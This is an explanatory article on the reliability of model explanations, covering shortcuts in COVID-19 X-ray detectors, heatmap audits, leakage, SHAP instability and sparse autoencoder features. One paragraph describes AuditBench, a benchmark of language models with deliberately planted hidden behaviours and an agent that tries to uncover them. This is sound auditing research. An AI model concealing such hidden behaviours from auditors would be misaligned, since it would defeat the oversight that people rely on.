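Early in the pandemic, many teams built COVID-19 detectors from two collections of X-rays, one containing only infected patients and the other only uninfected ones. Any feature that distinguished the collections therefore also distinguished infected from uninfected patients. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a detector in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, using 408 COVID-19 images from journal figures and websites, and NIH's collection of 112,120 X-rays as the uninfected cases.

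The detector did very well on new images from these sources, but lost half its performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Training it instead on the Spanish images, where both groups came from one region, also gave high scores on other images from that region and low scores elsewhere. The gap remained when the researchers tried simpler networks, and when they counted a Spanish patient as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19.

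Here too, external validation revealed the problem first. Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* also reports that the researchers saw the drop on new data and then decided to look for the shortcuts.

This time the researchers explained the detectors themselves. The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also left-right markers, arrows, the edges of the image and the outline of the heart. The researchers then trained a second system to redraw uninfected patients' X-rays to resemble COVID-19 images, and vice versa. When making an X-ray look like COVID-19, the system made the lungs cloudier, as a radiologist would expect. But its redrawn images also had markers added or removed and edges changed.

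They swapped the markers between a COVID-19 image and an uninfected one. The detector's odds of COVID-19 fell about 280-fold for the COVID-19 image and rose about a million-fold for the uninfected one. They also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and almost none had as large an effect. Moving an uninfected patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they tended to be in the COVID-19 images, raised the odds about 700-fold.

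The explanations identified causes of the drop that a developer could remove. They also showed how some shortcuts can survive an external test. The position of the patient differed between infected and uninfected patients in both collections, so a detector that relies on position scores higher for doing so even on external data. Networks could also recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in images from new hospitals, and either could act as a shortcut wherever it correlates with infection. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the detectors' performance came from real signs of COVID-19, and that hospitals should require explanations before using such models.

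Their evidence supports a more limited conclusion. The heatmaps pointed to possible causes of the problem, which the researchers confirmed with hand-edited images. They knew from the external test that something was wrong before they made any maps. If the model had done well on that test, the maps that highlighted the lungs might have reassured them.

### Looking for a shortcut nobody suspects

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied the case without that advance knowledge. They describe an engineer who receives a finished network for diagnosing knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag in the corner of the image. They ask whether she could discover this from explanations.

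The researchers trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, to assess knee X-rays and to name dog breeds. For some networks, they added a signal (a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background) to every training image of one class. They counted a network as defective if adding the signal to other images switched its answer to that class more than 85% of the time. In the non-defective networks, this happened less than 10% of the time.

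They then tested three kinds of explanation. The first was heatmaps made by four gradient methods. The second was TCAV, which takes a user's examples of a concept, such as stripes, and measures how much that concept affects an output. The third ranked the training images by their influence on a prediction.

Heatmaps did fairly well on visible signals when the inspector knew what to look for. The researchers compared each map with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0.5 to 0.7 means moderately similar. For bone age, the four methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81. TCAV also detected tags and stripes when the researchers tested for them specifically. No method reliably detected the blurred background, even when the researchers knew it was there.

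An inspector who doesn't know about the tag may look only at images without one, where there is no tag to highlight. Adebayo and colleagues simulated this by comparing maps from defective and sound networks on images without the tag. For bone age, one method's maps were highly similar (0.75), so nothing in them would have raised concern. The other three methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39, which the researchers also count as a failure to reveal the tag. That is debatable, because those scores indicate weak similarity on their own scale. But the engineer has no sound network to compare hers with, so she would not know that her maps were unusual.

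*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) was more favourable, concluding that some post hoc explanations may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts. It also compares models that have a shortcut with models that don't. This comparison can show that an explanation contains information about the shortcut, but a person may still be unable to find that information.

Heatmaps also gave false alarms, highlighting tags that the researchers had added to images even when sound networks ignored them. On the dog task, similarity to the map expected from a network that relied on the tag was 0.73 to 0.81 for sound networks and 0.71 to 0.88 for defective ones, so the maps barely distinguished the two. *Feature salience* (2026), which used watermarks and changes in lightness, similarly concludes that explanations depend on how conspicuous a feature is, not how useful it is for the task. If so, a highlighted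 marker is a reason to run the swap test but isn't by itself evidence of a shortcut.

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. The participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed network for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned one group about possible shortcuts and told the other group nothing. These are the median ratings:

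| What participants saw | Sound network, no warning | Defective network, no warning | Sound network, warning | Defective network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmap (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, people who saw explanations rated the defective network 3 instead of 4. The explanations seem to have made them a little more cautious, but not enough to reject the network. Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that explanations can help people confirm a suspicion about a visible shortcut but are poor at prompting one.

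### Automating the search

One weakness of Adebayo's set-up is that people look at explanations one image at a time. A shortcut might be easier to spot if software gathered hundreds of explanations and reported what they had in common. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025), a review of such methods, describes some that look for unusual explanations and others that look for unusual concepts inside the network.

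Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, built a search of this kind for sound. They trained networks to recognise five sounds, using recordings where the target sound always came with another one, such as applause with laughter. The search runs without information about which sound they paired with the target. It silences short pieces of a recording to find which ones most affect the network's answer, and six audio-language models describe those pieces. A language model then picks out the descriptions that recur across 30 recordings, and the search reports those that came from at least three of the six models.

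The accuracy scores below are the average of two shares: the target recordings the network recognised and the other recordings it correctly rejected.

| Target and accompanying sound | Accuracy with the accompanying sound | Accuracy without it | What the search reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | Laughter, applause |
| Car, male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | Male speech, car engine |
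| Liquid, female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | Speaking, water splashing |
| Bird, wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | Bird chirping, continuous sound |
| Dog, clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | Dog barking, sneezing, grunting, whimpering |

The drops in accuracy show that four of the networks learned the shortcut. The search clearly identified three of the four sounds but described the fourth, wind, only vaguely. The dog network didn't learn to use the clock, and the search didn't find one there. In networks trained without the accompanying sounds, the search found none of them.

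This is a better result than Adebayo's for shortcuts that nobody named in advance, but it comes from five pairs of sounds and one type of network. A person still has to interpret the list. For the applause network without laughter, the search returned "beep" and "explosion", which were artefacts of cut-off music and misheard clapping. A reader could also think "laughter" reasonable alongside "applause" unless they know that the network will have to recognise applause without laughter.

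Automated searches do worse when the shortcut is complicated or exceptions to it are rare. Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy, a method that sorts heatmaps into groups so that a person can see which strategies a network uses. They used small collections of images with very strong shortcuts, as a hospital might have. SpRAy worked poorly with complex features and with very small groups, such as the few ill patients whose images lack the usual marker, who are also the patients the network is most likely to get wrong. Explanations were more useful for correcting networks, and correction methods that used them generally worked better than those that didn't. The most consistent one adds altered copies of the training images, chosen with the help of counterfactual explanations, to break the link between the shortcut and the answer.

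An interpretable model can rely on shortcuts too. In the user study for *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), participants saw the concepts that two interpretable image models relied on and marked the ones that seemed irrelevant. The instructions told them that the models had shortcuts and gave the wolf and snow as an example, so the study did not test whether people would notice the shortcuts unprompted.

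*AuditBench* (2026) tests whether an investigator can discover hidden behaviours in language models. It provides 56 models in which researchers planted such behaviours, along with an AI agent that tries to uncover them using different tools. Tools that examine a model's internal activity sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that sent the model many varied prompts and looked at the replies. Some tools that worked well on their own did not help the agent. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that results with planted behaviours may not carry over to behaviours that arise naturally. The same caution applies to planted tags and laughter.

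### Leakage and the sepsis model

A model can also do worse than expected in a new setting because its original test score was wrong. *Leakage* occurs when information from the test cases gets into training, or when the inputs contain information that would not be available in real use. Anyone who reruns the code gets the same inflated score, so the result is reproducible in the strict sense, but the model scores lower on new data. In 2023, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan documented leakage across many scientific fields. In their case study of civil war prediction, complex models lost their apparent advantage over logistic regression once the errors were corrected.

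Whether an explanation can reveal leakage depends on where the leak is. Suppose a team has 10,000 blood measurements for each of 100 patients, and none of the measurements is related to the disease. The team picks the ten that best separate the sick from the healthy among all 100 patients, and only then sets some patients aside for testing. The ten measurements will seem to work on the test patients because the team used those patients' data to choose them. An attribution would correctly show that the model uses these ten measurements, and a doctor might even think of reasons they matter. The error is in the order of the steps, and someone could find it by reading the code.

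The same is true when X-rays of one patient end up in both the training and test sets, since the network may simply recognise the patient. Zech and colleagues and DeGrave and colleagues avoided this by keeping all of a patient's images in the same set. No explanation of their finished models would have shown whether they had done so.

An explanation is more likely to reveal that a model will fail when one of the inputs gives away the answer. Many NIH patients with a collapsed lung have a chest tube in their X-ray because doctors have already begun treating them. Zech and colleagues point out that a network may learn to detect the tube and then miss untreated patients in an emergency department. External validation could easily fail to catch this, since hospitals everywhere treat collapsed lungs with tubes. A radiologist who saw a heatmap centred on the tube would understand the problem at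 once, much as the doctors did with the asthma rule.

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is a harder case. Bektaş and Gönen use it to illustrate why models need external validation, since a sepsis model from one institution may not work at another with different patients. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of a widely distributed proprietary sepsis model from Epic, a large supplier of hospital record software. The model ranked patients much less accurately than the company had reported. It missed most patients who developed sepsis and raised alerts for many who did not.

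An explanation might have revealed part of the problem with a model like this. For instance, if an order for antibiotics raises the score, an attribution can show it, and a doctor will realise that whoever ordered the antibiotics already suspected an infection. But a list of inputs doesn't show how many patients a model will miss. To find that out, someone had to compare the alerts with what happened to the patients.

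### Explanations that are better for some surgeons than others

Explanations can change from one setting to another. In *A multi-institutional study using artificial intelligence to provide reliable and fair feedback*, Kiyasseh, Laca and colleagues (2023) studied a system that watches videos of robot-assisted prostate surgery, rates the surgeon's skill at handling and driving a needle, and highlights the moments that mattered most for the rating. They trained it on videos of 19 surgeons at the University of Southern California, then used it on videos of 18 surgeons at a German hospital and five in Houston.

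Two trained raters marked the moments that showed poor technique, and the researchers measured how well the system's highlights matched those moments. A perfect match scores 1, while random highlights would score about 0.3 because the raters marked roughly 30% of each video. Kiyasseh and colleagues call a high score "reliable", but it shows only that the highlights are plausible, not that they are faithful.

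For needle handling, the highlights scored 0.49 at USC, 0.63 in Germany and 0.55 in Houston. At USC, they scored about 0.54 for surgeons operating on smaller prostates and 0.47 for those operating on larger ones. There was no difference between these groups in Germany, and in Houston the highlights scored higher for surgeons operating on larger prostates, 0.63 against 0.58. A check at USC alone would therefore have misidentified which surgeons would get worse feedback in Houston.

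The highlights were also a poor guide to whether the ratings were right. They matched the human raters better in Houston than at USC, but the AUC for the skill ratings was lower in Houston (0.795 against 0.849). This comparison is rough because the Houston AUC varied a lot between versions of the system.

The researchers then trained the system to predict both the human markings and the skill rating. For needle handling, the match rose to 0.68 at USC, 0.72 in Germany and 0.70 in Houston, although they trained the system only on USC videos. For needle driving, the match improved little, but the AUC of the ratings rose from 0.800 to 0.837 in Germany and from 0.728 to 0.757 in Houston. These gains are about as large as the variation between versions, so they are only weak evidence that learning human reasons helps a model work elsewhere.

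### Inspection and external validation

The two checks miss different faults:

| Fault | External validation | Reading explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Markers that differ between hospitals | Accuracy drops | Can show it, if the image contains a marker and the reader is suspicious |
| Chest tubes and other signs of treatment common to most hospitals | May miss it | Can show it to a reader who knows the treatment |
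| Blur or scanner traces across the whole image | Accuracy drops if the new images lack them | Heatmaps rarely show it |
| The same patients in training and test data | Accuracy drops | Cannot show it |
| Different patients or a later period | Accuracy often drops | Cannot show how much |

A model's performance can vary with the period of data collection, even within one institution. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) report that a COVID-19 detector had an AUC of 0.76 on one set of patients and 0.67 on a second set from the same institution, collected over a period that ran almost a year longer. An explanation might help to find the reason for such a drop, but measuring its size requires testing the model on new patients.

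Researchers can also find some shortcuts without explaining any model, by checking the data first. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each respond to a single property of an image, such as sharpness. If one of these networks can separate the COVID-19 images in a collection from the rest, a detector trained on that collection could use the same property. The test found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a widely available public collection, but found neither in three collections curated by medical professionals. Heatmaps have trouble showing properties like sharpness. As with TCAV, though, someone must think of a property before testing for it.

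External validation is therefore the only one of these checks that can measure a failure nobody anticipated, though the estimate can be imprecise. Indiana supplied 3,807 X-rays but only 39 with pneumonia, so the pooled network's AUC of 0.815 there had a 95% confidence interval from 0.745 to 0.885. A heatmap can't narrow that interval, but it can suggest a fault that is much easier to test for. A hospital that suspects the markers are the problem can swap them on X-rays it already has, before it spends months collecting new cases.

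## Does repeating the analysis give the same explanation?

A hospital that starts swapping markers because of one heatmap is relying on a single run of the analysis. Another run might have highlighted something else, because the result partly depends on chance. The training data are a sample of the patients the team could have had, training starts from random parameters, and many explanation methods estimate their numbers from random samples. Any of these can change the explanation even if the type of model and the explanation method stay the same. Switching explanation methods can change it further.

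### Resampling the data

Gan and colleagues measured how much the choice of training cases affects feature importance rankings, using public tabular datasets that ranged from spam emails to gene activity in tumours. They split each dataset at random 100 times, with 70% of the cases for training and 30% for testing. They retrained the models on each split and ranked the features by importance, using 14 methods. Any two training sets share about 70% of their cases, so this is a fairly mild change.

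To compare two rankings, they took the top k features from each and calculated the Jaccard score, which is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose the top three features are kidney disease, age and blood pressure in one split, and age, kidney disease and smoking in another. The two lists contain four different features and share two of them, so the score is 2/4, or 0.5. Identical lists score 1 and lists with nothing in common score 0.

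The Jaccard score ignores order, so Gan and colleagues also used average overlap, which is the mean share of features that the lists have in common at each depth. Here the two lists share none of their top one, both of their top two, and two of their top three, so the average overlap is (0 + 1 + 0.67)/3, or 0.56. If both lists had ranked kidney disease first and age second, average overlap would rise to 0.89, but the Jaccard score would still be 0.5. A third measure, Kendall's tau, is based on pairs of features that the two lists rank in opposite orders.

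Most methods had low stability scores, especially in classification, where the model predicts a category rather than a quantity. On one DNA dataset, shuffling one feature at a time and measuring how much worse a random forest performed gave an average overlap above 0.9. Every other method scored below 0.3. No method was the most stable on every dataset, and the simplest models weren't always more stable than complex ones.

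The models' predictions were more stable than the rankings. As with the two surgery formulas, this can happen when two features carry overlapping information, because changing a few patients in the training set may be enough to make a model switch from one feature to the other.

Gan and colleagues found no association between a method's accuracy and the stability of its rankings. The relationship was statistically significant on only two datasets, and on one of these it was because neural networks did very badly on both measures. The study could have missed a weak link, since it had about a dozen datasets per task and very noisy results, but a good test score still can't replace a check of stability.

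The overlap scores are hard to compare across datasets, though. A bike-rental dataset in the study has only 13 features, so any two top-ten lists must share at least seven and score at least 7/13, or 0.54. A tumour dataset has 13,244 features, and two random top-ten lists would almost never share any. A low score on the tumour data may mean that many genes carry the same information, in which case no short list could be stable.

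### Retraining with a new seed

In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) kept the data the same and separately varied the random seed for training the model and the seed for sampling the records that SHAP uses as its baseline. They tested five kinds of model, from decision trees to neural networks, on two loan datasets, an income dataset and a diabetes dataset, with five runs for each seed they varied.

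On the two small datasets, with 392 and 988 cases, a new training seed generally changed the attributions more than a new SHAP seed did. On the two large ones, with about 45,000 cases each, the SHAP seed mattered more. A likely reason is that models trained on more data vary less between seeds, while SHAP drew 100 records regardless of dataset size. That is almost a third of the 313 patients in the diabetes training set but less than 0.3% of the 36,000 borrowers in the larger loan training set. Hwang and colleagues don't claim to have shown that dataset size is the cause.

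Knowing which seed caused the variation helps in interpreting it. Retraining produces a new model, so two different attributions can both be correct, as they were for the two surgery formulas. If only SHAP's sample changes, the model is the same and the differences are estimation error.

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) reports that heatmaps also vary with the training seed. The paper's scores, which compare how different networks rank whole regions of an image, stayed fairly stable across seeds, so a coarse summary may be repeatable even when the individual maps are not.

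The heatmap for an image can change as a single network continues training. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, took 2,430 chest X-rays that three networks classified correctly both partway through training and near the end. They compared the highlighted areas at the two stages using the Jaccard score, counting pixels instead of features. The average scores ranged from 0.38 to 0.78, depending on the network and the heatmap method. The networks' AUC also rose from about 0.97 to at least 0.99, so some of the change in the heatmaps may reflect real changes in the networks.

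### Random sampling inside the explainer

The versions of SHAP that Hwang and colleagues tested compute their baseline by averaging the model's outputs on a random sample of training records, so a different sample changes the attributions.

Hwang and colleagues use the term *explanation multiplicity* for several valid but substantially different explanations of the same case. Formally, it is present when

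Pr[δ(φ, φ′) > τ] ≥ α

Here φ and φ′ are the attributions from two independent runs, δ measures how much they disagree, τ is the threshold for counting a disagreement, and α is the minimum share of pairs of runs that must disagree for multiplicity to be present. Suppose δ is 1 minus the Jaccard score of the top three features, τ is 0.3 and α is 0.25. Replacing one feature gives a δ of 0.5, which exceeds τ, so multiplicity is present if at least a quarter of all pairs of runs have different sets of top three features.

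In their main example, a neural network gives a loan applicant a 94% chance of being a bad credit risk. One run of SHAP ranks the size of the loan, the applicant's existing credit lines and the length of the loan as the most important factors. Another run on the same network and applicant ranks savings, the state of the current account and credit history highest. An applicant who wanted to do better next time would get completely different advice from the two lists.

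The table gives results for this type of neural network on three of the datasets, with only SHAP's seed changing:

| Dataset | Cases | Pairs of runs with a different top three | Pairs with a different leading feature | Cases where five runs did not all agree on the leading feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 392 | 30% | 5.9% | 11.4% |
| Loan applications (German Credit) | 988 | 28% | 4.4% | 8.1% |
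| Loan defaults (Give Me Some Credit) | 45,000 | 49% | 42.9% | 67.7% |

On the income data, the top three differed in 24% of pairs.

When Hwang and colleagues instead measured how much the size of the attributions changed, almost none of the differences exceeded their threshold. Both results can be right. If four features have attributions of 0.051, 0.050, 0.049 and 0.048, a change of 0.002 can push one of them out of the top three. This hardly matters to a developer who sees all four numbers, but it matters to an applicant who sees only three reasons.

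The applicant in the example was not typical. No feature was in that applicant's top three in at least four of the five runs, whereas the median applicant in that dataset had three such features. Explanations usually varied more when the model's confidence was low, but on the loan-default data, explanations of high-confidence predictions sometimes varied just as much or more.

These results come from versions of SHAP that work with any model. The fast exact methods for decision trees avoid the noise that comes from randomly choosing which groups of features to try, but anyone who uses them with a sampled baseline still has to choose the sample.

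The problem also occurs with methods other than SHAP. *SAM* (2020) examined one that finds the important part of an image by gradually adjusting a mask laid over it. Starting from a different random mask changed the final heatmap, although less so for networks known as robust classifiers.

### Features inside a neural network

Mechanistic interpretability examines a network's own activity, but its explanations may still change when the analysis is repeated, because one of its most common tools is itself a network whose training depends on a random seed.

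At each layer, a language model represents a piece of text as a long list of numbers, its activations. The individual numbers are hard to interpret because the same one can be high for several unrelated subjects. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that turns this list into a longer one in which nearly every entry is zero, then tries to rebuild the original from the few that are left:

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

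Here h is the original list, each d is a fixed pattern of activity, and each z is that pattern's current strength. An autoencoder might turn 512 numbers into 8,192 and allow only 64 of them to be above zero. Training adjusts the patterns until the rebuilt list is close to the original. Because the autoencoder can use only a few patterns at a time, many of them come to respond to one recognisable thing, such as percentages or legal citations. Researchers call these patterns features too, though they are not inputs like age or blood pressure. To label a feature, a person or another language model looks at the texts that activate it most.

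The order of the features is arbitrary, so researchers compare two autoencoders by the directions of their features. They use cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for directions at right angles. Many studies count two features as the same above 0.7, which allows an angle of about 45 degrees. With hundreds of dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to a right angle, so a similarity above 0.7 is unlikely to arise by chance.

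In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same language model, using the same text in the same order and changing only the random seed. Two runs on Pythia 160M, a small language model, shared only 42% of their 32,768 features. Two runs on the much larger Llama 3 8B shared 30% of about 131,000 features. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical run appeared in none of the other eight.

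Some features that appeared in only one of two runs were still easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label was a good predictor of when it would be active. The feature that best matched it in the other run responded to fragments of words. A clear label is therefore not evidence that another run would find the same feature. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features found in a run are a useful way to divide up a network's activity, not a complete list of the features it "truly" uses.

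In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, an older language model, and found that the average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most features reappeared in either nearly every run or almost none. The unstable ones tended to respond to rare and superficial things, such as punctuation or parts of words. Removing stable features damaged the rebuilt activations and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

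Gerasimov and colleagues also found that each run's unstable features together cover much the same part of the network's activity, although the runs divide it up differently. This is reassuring for someone who wants to know what a network mostly relies on. It is less helpful to an auditor looking for one rare behaviour, because the feature for it might appear in one run and not the next.

How much two runs agree also depends on the autoencoder's settings. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained from three seeds on another small model. When 64 features could be active at once, about 64% of features appeared in all three runs. With 128, 56% did. With 256, 3% did, partly because most features were hardly ever active. All three runs used the same text in the same order, which probably made their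 features easier to match.

More training data increases agreement between autoencoders, but more slowly than it improves how well they rebuild activations. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of text with one trained on 500 million tokens, which are words or parts of words. With 5 million tokens, one type of autoencoder rebuilt the activations nearly as well as the one trained on 500 million, but only 2% of its features closely matched that autoencoder's features. With 50 million tokens, 29% did.

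*PhysSAE* (2026) reports a similar problem in networks trained to solve physics equations. Matched features from autoencoders trained with different random seeds had an average similarity of only about 0.35. However, a coarser measure of where causal influence lay was stable when the researchers retrained the physics networks.

The text used to train an autoencoder matters as well as the seed. The refusal example that Lee and colleagues cite comes from Kissane and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*. They trained two autoencoders on the activations of the same small chat model, one using chat conversations and the other using web text. They had already identified the direction in the model's activity linked to refusing harmful requests by comparing its average activity on harmful and harmless instructions.

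The chat autoencoder had a feature that responded fairly cleanly to the end of a harmful request. The web-text autoencoder had no such feature, and its closest one responded more broadly to mentions of harm, such as the word "bomb". It took more than 32 web-text features to reconstruct the refusal direction better than a single chat feature did. Kissane and colleagues suggest that harmful instructions are so rare in web text that the autoencoder doesn't learn a feature for them. They trained only one autoencoder on each dataset, so the seed could explain some of the difference, but the gap is large and their explanation is plausible. An auditor who had only the web-text autoencoder could wrongly conclude that the model has no clear internal signal for refusal.

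### Making explanations steadier

The simplest remedy for sampling noise is a larger sample. When Hwang and colleagues increased SHAP's baseline from 100 records to 1,600 on the loan-default data, the share of pairs with a different top three fell from 49% to 19%. Using every training record brought the share to about zero on the diabetes data. On the loan applications, it stayed at roughly 9% to 13% for neural networks, probably because SHAP still evaluated only 1,024 of the 65,536 possible combinations of the 16 features. Larger samples also take more computation. Even with 100 records, explaining 9,000 loan-default cases once took about 24 hours on a powerful graphics processor.

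Averaging several runs also reduces random error, which shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so four runs halve it. But averaging is only appropriate when the model stays the same. Averaging the attributions from the two surgery formulas would give 40 for kidney disease and 10 for smoking, which is wrong for both formulas. Those figures would be right only if the hospital based its decisions on the average of the two formulas' scores.

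Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several sparse autoencoders trained with different seeds, removed near-duplicates, and built a new autoencoder from the features that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it rebuilt the activations almost as well as an ordinary one. Lim and colleagues offer a check that needs less computation, using six statistics from a single run to predict which features will reappear. In their main test it had an AUC of 0.87. To their surprise, the best single sign that a feature would reappear was that its direction lay close to those of other features in the same autoencoder.

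A team can also report how much the explanation varies. Hwang and colleagues did this for the applicant in their example, using five runs:

| Feature | Median attribution | Range | Range of ranks | Runs in the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.055 | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1 to 4 | 3 of 5 |
| Current account | 0.050 | 0.025 to 0.065 | 1 to 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Size of loan | 0.042 | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1 to 6 | 3 of 5 |
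| Credit history | 0.038 | 0.005 to 0.047 | 3 to 11 | 3 of 5 |
| Length of loan | 0.020 | 0.015 to 0.070 | 2 to 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Existing credit lines | 0.004 | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2 to 11 | 1 of 5 |

A bank that saw this table would know not to give the applicant any three of these as the main reasons. However, the ranges cover only the noise between runs, and a method can have narrow ranges around the wrong values. Replacing the random sample with 100 representative records, chosen by a clustering method called k-means, can make SHAP steadier. On the loan-default data, runs that used k-means agreed closely with one another. But for a decision tree, their top three features differed from those SHAP gave with all the training records in 89% of comparisons, compared with 6% for ordinary random samples. The clustered records amount to a different baseline, so these runs consistently measured each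 feature's contribution against that baseline instead of the full training data.

Fixing the seed is easy and lets an auditor reproduce exactly the explanation that a bank gave a customer. But it doesn't make that explanation right, and the bank could try several seeds and keep the explanation it prefers. If credit history is among the top three factors in 60% of runs, a lender that wants to leave it out of the top three has a 92% chance of finding a seed that does so within five tries.

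A shared seed can also make separate results seem to confirm each other. Other researchers had found that features in Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, matched well from one layer to the next. Paulo and Belrose learned from the team at Google DeepMind that every autoencoder in the collection had started from the same seed, which may explain some of the agreement. *Aligned Training* (2026) similarly attributes the apparent gains of a method for making autoencoders more stable to the runs' shared starting values. Testing whether a feature would turn up again requires training with a different seed.

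## Why do different methods and equally accurate models give different reasons?

Larger samples and repeated runs can remove much of the random variation from an explanation, but the reasons may still change if the team picks a different explanation method or a different model that is just as accurate.

### One prediction, several explanations

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) studied conflicts between methods that explain the same prediction. They first interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on one prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. Most called it a conflict if the methods picked different top features, ordered them differently or gave one of them opposite signs. One had seen two explanations of a loan denial that disagreed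 on whether a past bankruptcy counted towards denial or against it. All but one thought the raw numbers from different methods couldn't be compared directly.

Krishna and colleagues then measured how often six explanation methods conflicted. They used four gradient-based methods, LIME, and a version of SHAP that works with any model. They ran the sampling methods until extra samples made little difference, or used far more samples than usual, so random noise can't explain much of the conflict.

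In one study, researchers trained a neural network on data from 4,937 defendants to predict whether COMPAS, a commercial tool used in American courts, had labelled them as high or low risk for reoffending. They then used six explanation methods to rank the network's seven input features. For 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods, the two rankings were negatively correlated for multiple defendants, meaning that features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. Conflicts were worse for a network that sorted news articles by topic, where most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of their top 11 words in the same position.

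For photographs, how closely the methods agreed depended on what counted as a feature. LIME and SHAP ranked large patches of an image very similarly, with a correlation of 0.90. Two gradient methods ranked single pixels, and their rankings were almost uncorrelated (0.001).

On the COMPAS data, the gradient methods fell into two groups. The plain gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. Integrated Gradients agreed with a method that multiplies each gradient by the feature's value. The two groups disagreed strongly with each other, which can happen even with a simple model. Suppose a model's output is 10x + y, and a patient has x = 1 and y = 30. The gradients are 10 and 1, so x looks more important. Multiplying them by the patient's values gives 10 and 30, so y looks more important. Adding one unit to x would change the output more than adding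 one unit to y, but y accounts for most of this patient's output. The signs can conflict too. If a model's score rises by 3 points for each unit of income, measured from the average, an applicant 2 units below the average has a gradient of +3 but a contribution of −6.

Krishna and colleagues also asked 25 people, about half of them from industry, which of two explanations for a COMPAS prediction they would rely on when the two disagreed. Participants chose SHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it and gradient times input in 7%. In a third of cases they preferred a method for its theory or because it was newer, and in another third because the explanation matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition favors the most plausible explanation, which may not be the most faithful to the model.

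Fourteen of them had met such conflicts in their own work. Seven used personal rules of thumb to choose between explanations, five didn't know how to choose, and two suggested measuring how faithful each explanation was. The paper's figure of 86% for people with no principled way to resolve a conflict refers to the first two groups, or 12 of the 14 people.

### Should the methods agree at all?

Sarpong and Commey reply that many of these methods compute different quantities, "so it would be strange if they agreed". A conflict is informative about the model, they argue, only if the methods use the same baseline, treat missing features in the same way, and match in their other settings. They propose four steps for telling whether a disagreement is real:

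1. Check that both methods explain the same output, such as a probability or a raw score, and divide the input into the same units, such as pixels or patches.
2. Compare their baselines and the way each one fills in missing features.
3. Estimate each method's sampling error by comparing it with a much longer run.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if everything in the first three steps matches.

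Krishna and colleagues largely controlled for sampling error, so much of the disagreement they measured arises because the methods compute different quantities. For example, SHAP uses a baseline and a plain gradient doesn't, so checking a conflict between them stops at step 2. Knowing this doesn't help a doctor who has two conflicting lists of reasons and doesn't know which quantity she needs, and most software doesn't prompt her to specify one.

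Methods can disagree even when the output and baseline are the same and there is no sampling error. For example, if a model outputs a²b, we can explain the case a = b = 1 from a baseline where both are 0. SHAP gives 0.5 to each feature, while Integrated Gradients gives 2/3 to a and 1/3 to b. Both divide the same total of 1, but SHAP switches each feature on in a single step, and Integrated Gradients raises both gradually along a straight path. Sarpong and Commey would attribute the disagreement to this choice of path. They also cite a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no attribution method can have even a short list of desirable properties at once, so a better method could not remove the need to choose.

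*On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection from radar images, treats strong disagreement between methods as a warning against trusting a single explanation without further checks. It adds that methods can agree and all be wrong, so agreement doesn't prove that their explanations are faithful to the model.

The choice of explanation method can change which model seems more dependable. Elangovan and Ting measured how much each model's heatmaps overlapped between two stages of training. With LayerCAM, InceptionV3 looked more stable than DenseNet201, with an overlap of 0.78 compared with 0.70. With Grad-CAM++, DenseNet201 looked more stable, with 0.69 compared with 0.64. They conclude that anyone who claims a model has stable explanations should name the method or test several.

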